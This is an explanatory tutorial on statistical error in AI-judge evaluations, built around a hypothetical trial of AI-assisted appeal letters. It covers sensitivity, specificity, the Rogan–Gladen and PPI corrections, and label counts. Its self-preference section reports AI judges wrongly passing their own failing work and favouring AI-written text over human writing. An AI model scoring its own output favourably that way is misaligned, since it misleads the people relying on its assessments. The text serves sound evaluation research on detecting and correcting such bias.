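In the invented validation of the AI judge, the judge passed 18% of the bad letters written with AI and 5% of the bad letters written without it. As a result, the uplift was 16 percentage points by the judge's scores and 10 by the advisers'. Sensitivity (the share of good letters that a scorer passes) and specificity (the share of bad letters that it fails) are enough to predict this kind of distortion for any pass-or-fail scorer, whether a person, a program or a language model.

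### Equal errors shrink the difference

If θ is the true share of good letters in an arm, the scorer's pass rate will on average be

observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term counts good letters that pass, and the second counts bad letters that slip through. Collecting the parts that contain θ gives

observed pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity).

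If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, the final term is also the same and disappears when the team subtracts one arm from the other:

observed uplift = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true uplift.

The multiplier, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that passes good and bad letters equally often.

Suppose 40% of the unaided letters and 50% of the AI-assisted letters are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It passes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 48% of the unaided letters and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55% of the AI-assisted ones. The measured uplift is 7 points instead of the true 10, because the judge's errors multiply the true difference by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.7 here.

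Both measured pass rates are also too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low pass rates and understates high ones. This judge switches from overstating to understating at a true pass rate of two-thirds.

Scoring errors are fairly benign when their rates are the same in both arms. The uplift keeps its direction, and if AI has no effect, the study will show none on average. But the trial must be larger. Detecting the true rise from 40% to 50% would take about 385 letters per arm, while detecting the measured rise from 48% to 55% takes about 795.

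### Unequal errors can create a difference

Now suppose the judge wrongly passes bad letters more often when they were written with AI, so that its specificity for AI-assisted letters is 0.7 instead of 0.8.

| | True pass rate, without and with AI | Observed pass rate, without and with AI | Observed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 40%, 50% | 48%, 55% | 7 points |
| Lower specificity with AI | 40%, 50% | 48%, 60% | 12 points |
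| Lower specificity with AI, no true uplift | 40%, 40% | 48%, 54% | 6 points |

This is differential error, and it can exaggerate an effect, invent one, or hide one. A judge with a specificity of 0.8 in both arms might fail more of the good AI-assisted letters because they sounded formulaic. If that lowered its sensitivity in the AI arm to 0.8, it would pass 50% of all AI-assisted letters, and the 10-point gain would be measured as 2 points.

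Differential error is more likely to produce a false positive in a larger trial. If there were no true uplift, the judge in the last row would produce a statistically significant gain about 39% of the time with 385 letters per arm and about 97% of the time with 2,000.

This distortion is hard to detect from the usual agreement figures. In the last row, the judge scores 81% of all letters correctly, and its kappa is about 0.62, which is "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

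*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows the same problem with real essays. Students learning English in the United States had written 860 essays on four topics, and trained raters' scores showed no significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six AI judges from different providers. In a check on 30 essays per topic, their weighted kappa with the human raters was 0.66. Yet the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), mainly because the judges overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

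Arawjo also simulated many biased judges. For scores on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge's scores contain little random noise to obscure it. For pass-or-fail scores, false findings were less common at higher kappa, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. These rates depend on the biases that Arawjo built into the simulations, so they show that false findings can occur despite high agreement, but not how often they occur in practice.

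### Length, order and fluency

AI help can cause differential error because it changes a letter's form as well as its substance. Letters in the AI arm may be longer, smoother and more alike than those in the other arm, and a judge that responds to any of these features will make different mistakes in the two arms.

Reply length is the best-known suspected source of scoring error, though it may matter less than it used to. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and correlated the difference in length between two replies with the judge's choice. They found no correlation above 0.011, whereas they cite effects of 20% to 40% from research in 2023. Their test used only one rubric for comparing pairs of replies. The correlations are also puzzlingly small, because if longer replies are better on average, even a fair judge should choose them more often.

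A judge that rewards length can hide a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a student rewrites the instructions for an interview-practice tool so that its feedback is plainer and shorter. The new feedback is truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge rates it 0.08 points worse. The judge's intraclass correlation with human scores is 0.83, so it would have passed a conventional check. Arawjo chose the size of the length bias so that it would almost cancel the improvement.

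The order in which a judge sees two pieces of work can affect which one it chooses. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of replies in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points.

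If the appeal-letter team always showed the AI-assisted letter in the favoured position, a judge like Qwen 3 8B would prefer it in about 69% of pairs of equal quality. Randomizing the order removes this bias from the average. Judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict flips also removes some of the noise.

Fluency is harder to isolate. The closest evidence comes from *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 models each wrote a cover letter for each of the same 500 candidates, and nine of them scored the letters from 1 to 10. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and letters by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 points below, a gap of about one point for the same candidates. Pagan and colleagues attribute the gap to features such as readability and how closely a letter matches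 the job advertisement.

Some of this preference may be fair, since a recruiter might also want a readable letter that addresses the job. The study also has no letters written by people, so it can't show how an AI judge would treat unaided writing. The largest advantage fell from 0.45 points to 0.12 when the judges could also see the candidate's CV, which is the study's most useful result for the appeal letters. The charity's judge should therefore see the payslips and the refusal, so that it can base its score on more than the prose.

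### Self-preference or better work?

Language models may also favour their own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas or whether code passes a test. They counted how often a judge wrongly passed work that had failed. On the coding tasks, most of the 12 judges wrongly passed their own work more often than work by unrelated models. The rate was 20 times as high for GPT-5, six times for GPT-oss-120B, and 1.8 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

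GPT-5 was right about 97% of the coding criteria overall, so the factor of 20 may be relative to a very low rate for other models' work. The tendency could also arise without any preference for a familiar style, because a model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code may well misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the code. Either way, the effect on a trial is the same. If the assistant misreads a payslip and a judge built on the same model repeats the misreading, the judge will pass a letter that contains the error.

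On the other checkable benchmark, nearly all the judges favoured their own outputs, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. On HealthBench, which scores medical advice against criteria that are often subjective, self-preference moved some models' scores by up to 10 points. That figure is measured against the majority vote of five AI judges, because there were no human verdicts for the replies.

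Some judge models are biased against their own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on a set of chatbot questions, depending on the judge. A team therefore can't assume the direction of the bias or correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

Choosing a judge from a different company than the assistant's is a sensible precaution, but judges from different companies still share some preferences. Pagan and colleagues' nine judges tended to agree on which model had written the best letter for a candidate, with an average rank correlation of 0.63. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five model families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference, and Arawjo's false finding came from a panel of six.

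A judge that passes more AI-assisted letters may be right to do so. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a judge's scores for its own work with its scores for other work can falsely suggest bias when the other work is worse. In a small experiment in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 Estonian school-leaving essays, and a GPT grader gave them an average of 26.95 points out of 27. The same grader gave students' essays an average of 18.2, while human graders gave the students' essays an average of 13.95. The AI's essays may have been much better, or the grader may have favored its own style, and only human scores for those 20 essays could separate the two explanations.

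Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tried to hold quality constant. They took 2,245 human-written résumés and had language models rewrite only the opening summary, so the candidate's record stayed the same. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. To account for differences in writing quality, they adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, and separately had 18 people judge some of the pairs without knowing who or what had written each summary.

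Self-preference against human writing still ranged from 67% to 82% for most of the models. These percentages are differences between two selection rates, so 82% on the feature-based measure means that the model would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Telling the judge to ignore where a summary came from, or adding smaller models to a vote, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. The models date from 2024. Some of the remaining preference could be fair, because no list of text features captures everything that makes a summary good.

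*Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes a more direct approach by subtracting a reference score from the judge's score for the same work. The appeal-letter team can do the equivalent by comparing letters that the advisers gave the same label. If the judge passes 30% of the bad letters written with AI and 20% of the bad letters written without it, it is biased toward AI-assisted letters. If it passes more AI-assisted letters only because more of them are good, its sensitivity and specificity will be about the same in both arms.

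This requires human labels for both kinds of letter. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) collected such labels for university application essays and used them to calibrate an AI judge's scores. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays, half of them probably written by people and half probably by AI.

### Working backwards from the error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It reverses the equation for the observed pass rate. For each arm, the team takes these steps:

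1. Have the judge score every letter, and note the share it passes.
2. Have advisers score a random sample of letters from the same arm.
3. Use the advisers' labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
4. Calculate

corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the AI arm in the second row of the table above, this gives (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50. For the other arm, it gives (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.40. The corrected uplift is 10 points, which is the true figure. (METR's division by the human baseline is the special case in which the scorer never passes bad work.)

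Correcting both arms with a single set of error rates, estimated from old letters that people wrote unaided, would make the result worse here. The corrected pass rate for the AI arm would be (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ 0.7 = 0.57, and the uplift would rise from an uncorrected 12 points to 17.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even larger failure in real data. Two small models answered biology questions with known answers, and the better model truly led by 4.8 percentage points. An AI judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put the better model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing the better model (J = 0.09, against 0.38 for the other). Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true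 lead, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

The interval becomes so wide because the formula divides by J. If J is 0.1, a 2-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected one. If J is zero, the formula is undefined. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge beats random guessing.

The correction can also fail when the judge finds no faults, as an AI judge did in a batch of conversations with an AI agent described in *Catching One in Five* (2026). If a judge never raises a false alarm, a reported rate of 0% stays at 0% after correction, whether the judge normally catches 90% of faults or 20%. People would have to read the conversations to find out how many faults it missed.

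### Adding the average human correction

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's scores are from the advisers' on average and shifts the judge's result by that amount:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all letters + average of (adviser's score − judge's score) on the doubly scored letters.

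A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The team again works through each arm separately:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on all letters | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Sample of 100 letters: advisers pass | 40 | 50 |
| Same sample: judge passes | 48 | 60 |
| Average of adviser minus judge | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |

In this example, the advisers' scores alone would have given the same answer. The judge helps when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the advisers had passed 54 of the 100 AI-assisted letters in the sample and the judge had passed 63. The judge passes only 60% of the whole arm, which suggests that the sampled letters are slightly better than average. PPI gives 0.60 + (0.54 − 0.63) = 0.51, which is closer to the truth than the advisers' 0.54.

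The method also works for numerical scores. In Arawjo's simulation of the judge that rewarded length, correcting with human scores for 15 pieces of feedback from each version changed an apparent loss of 0.08 points into an estimated gain of 1.43 (interval 0.53 to 2.32). Over 60 repeats of the simulation, the corrected gain averaged 1.46 points, close to the true 1.5, but the correction changed the verdict in only about 63% of cases. With the real essays, the corrected test no longer found a difference between topics (p = 0.31), and across 300 different samples of human labels it gave a false positive 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

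### How many human labels does a correction need?

A correction adds uncertainty because the team estimates it from a sample. In the appeal-letter trial, each arm has 355 letters left after the team sets aside those it used to tune the judge. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the uplift by how many of these letters the advisers score, for the judge whose specificity is lower in the AI arm.

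| Letters per arm that advisers score | Margin using advisers' scores alone | Margin using the judge with PPI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±25 points | ±21 points |
| 100 | ±14 points | ±12 points |
| 200 | ±10 points | ±9 points |
| 355 | ±7 points | ±7 points |

The judge's uncorrected scores give an uplift of 12 points with a margin of 7. That margin accounts for chance variation in which letters the trial collected but not for the judge's bias, so it makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. With 100 adviser labels per arm, the corrected uplift is 10 points, with an interval from −2 to 22. The trial can therefore no longer detect the 10-point gain that the team designed it to detect.

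A judge is more useful when there are many more letters than the advisers could read. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = L ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − L ÷ N)),

where L is the number of letters with human labels, N is the total number of letters and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. For the AI arm, ρ² is about 0.38, so 100 adviser labels among 355 letters are worth about 137. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using. Even at 0.4, adding 300 judge scores to 30 human labels is worth only about 17 extra labels.

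The formula applies to a refined version called PPI++, which gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

corrected pass rate = advisers' pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all letters − judge's pass rate in the sample).

The estimator is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and does not use the judge's scores when λ = 0. The team estimates the best λ from the doubly scored letters, so a poor judge does little harm if the sample is large enough to estimate λ well.

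Many judges would get a low weight. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If the verdicts were split evenly between two options, 68% agreement would give a ρ² of only about 0.13.

Rogan–Gladen usually needs more labels than PPI for the same precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has the smaller variance in large samples. In the AI arm, with 100 adviser labels and an unlimited number of judge scores, the margin of error for the pass rate would be about 13 points with Rogan–Gladen and 9 with PPI. The advisers' 100 scores alone would give a margin of 10 points, so adding the judge's scores with Rogan–Gladen would make the estimate less precise.

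Lee and colleagues, who favour Rogan–Gladen, acknowledge this problem. Their condition implies that a judge equally accurate on good and bad work must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat human scoring alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' replies, met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

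They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected pass rate there is about zero, so the lower part of the interval is cut off. With the same judge and a true pass rate of 50%, 200 labels would give an interval about 18 points wide for a single arm.

### When a correction fails

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled letters come from a different batch than the letters in the trial. Suppose the team reuses AI-assisted letters from a pilot in which only 25% were good, and the judge has the same sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 as in the trial. The judge passes 45% of the pilot letters, so the average correction is −20 points. With that correction, PPI gives the AI arm a pass rate of 40% instead of 50%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 50%, because it uses the labelled letters only to estimate sensitivity and specificity,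 which are the same in both batches.

That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change too. Error rates measured on pilot letters about duplicated payslips may be a poor guide to how a judge handles medical evidence, and a new version of the assistant may make its bad letters more convincing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used Rogan–Gladen to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. It estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 labelled pairs, and openly assumed that both held across 65,704 pairs.

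Estimating error rates from labels in only one arm causes the same problem, as in the example with the false uplift of 17 points. Checking whether the error rates match requires labels from both arms, so a team that has checked properly has little reason to use the same rates for both. Fiedler advises reporting the difference in J between the groups with an interval, but an interval that includes zero does not justify sharing error rates. In a comparison on mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, but shared error rates still produced an apparently clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

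The team must also choose at random, within each arm, which letters the advisers score. If advisers score only letters that look suspicious, the sample will contain too many of the judge's mistakes and the correction will be too large. Some researchers choose which items to label as results come in, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most PPI methods for evaluating AI assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier answers. The labelled letters must be separate from those the team used to tune the judge, as in the validation protocol.

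If the judge and the advisers agree on every letter in a small sample of 30, PPI makes no correction and adds no uncertainty, even though the judge could still be wrong about one letter in ten. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary letters to each arm's sample, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and saying so in the report.

Statistical correction cannot fix errors in the reference labels. Suppose the advisers are also swayed by fluent prose and pass 55 of the 100 AI-assisted letters in the sample, five of them wrongly. PPI would then estimate a 55% pass rate for the AI arm and an uplift of 15 points. More labels from the same advisers would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias. Blinding the advisers to the arm reduces this risk, though they may still infer the arm from a letter's style.

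Fiedler and Arawjo both publish reporting checklists. Between them, they ask researchers to name the correction, describe how they sampled the labelled items, and give the number of labels and the judge's error rates or correlation with human judgments for each group. Fiedler adds that when these figures look bad, researchers should weaken their claim rather than search for the formula that gives the most favourable estimate.

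The charity's report would give an uncorrected uplift of 12 points (5 to 19) and a corrected one of 10 points (−2 to 22). The corrected interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that the assistant helps, though anyone who saw only the uncorrected result would conclude that it does. Having three advisers score the other 510 letters would cost $30,600 and narrow the interval to about 3 to 17 points. The charity would then know that the assistant probably helps, but still not whether it delivers the ten points that would justify buying it.
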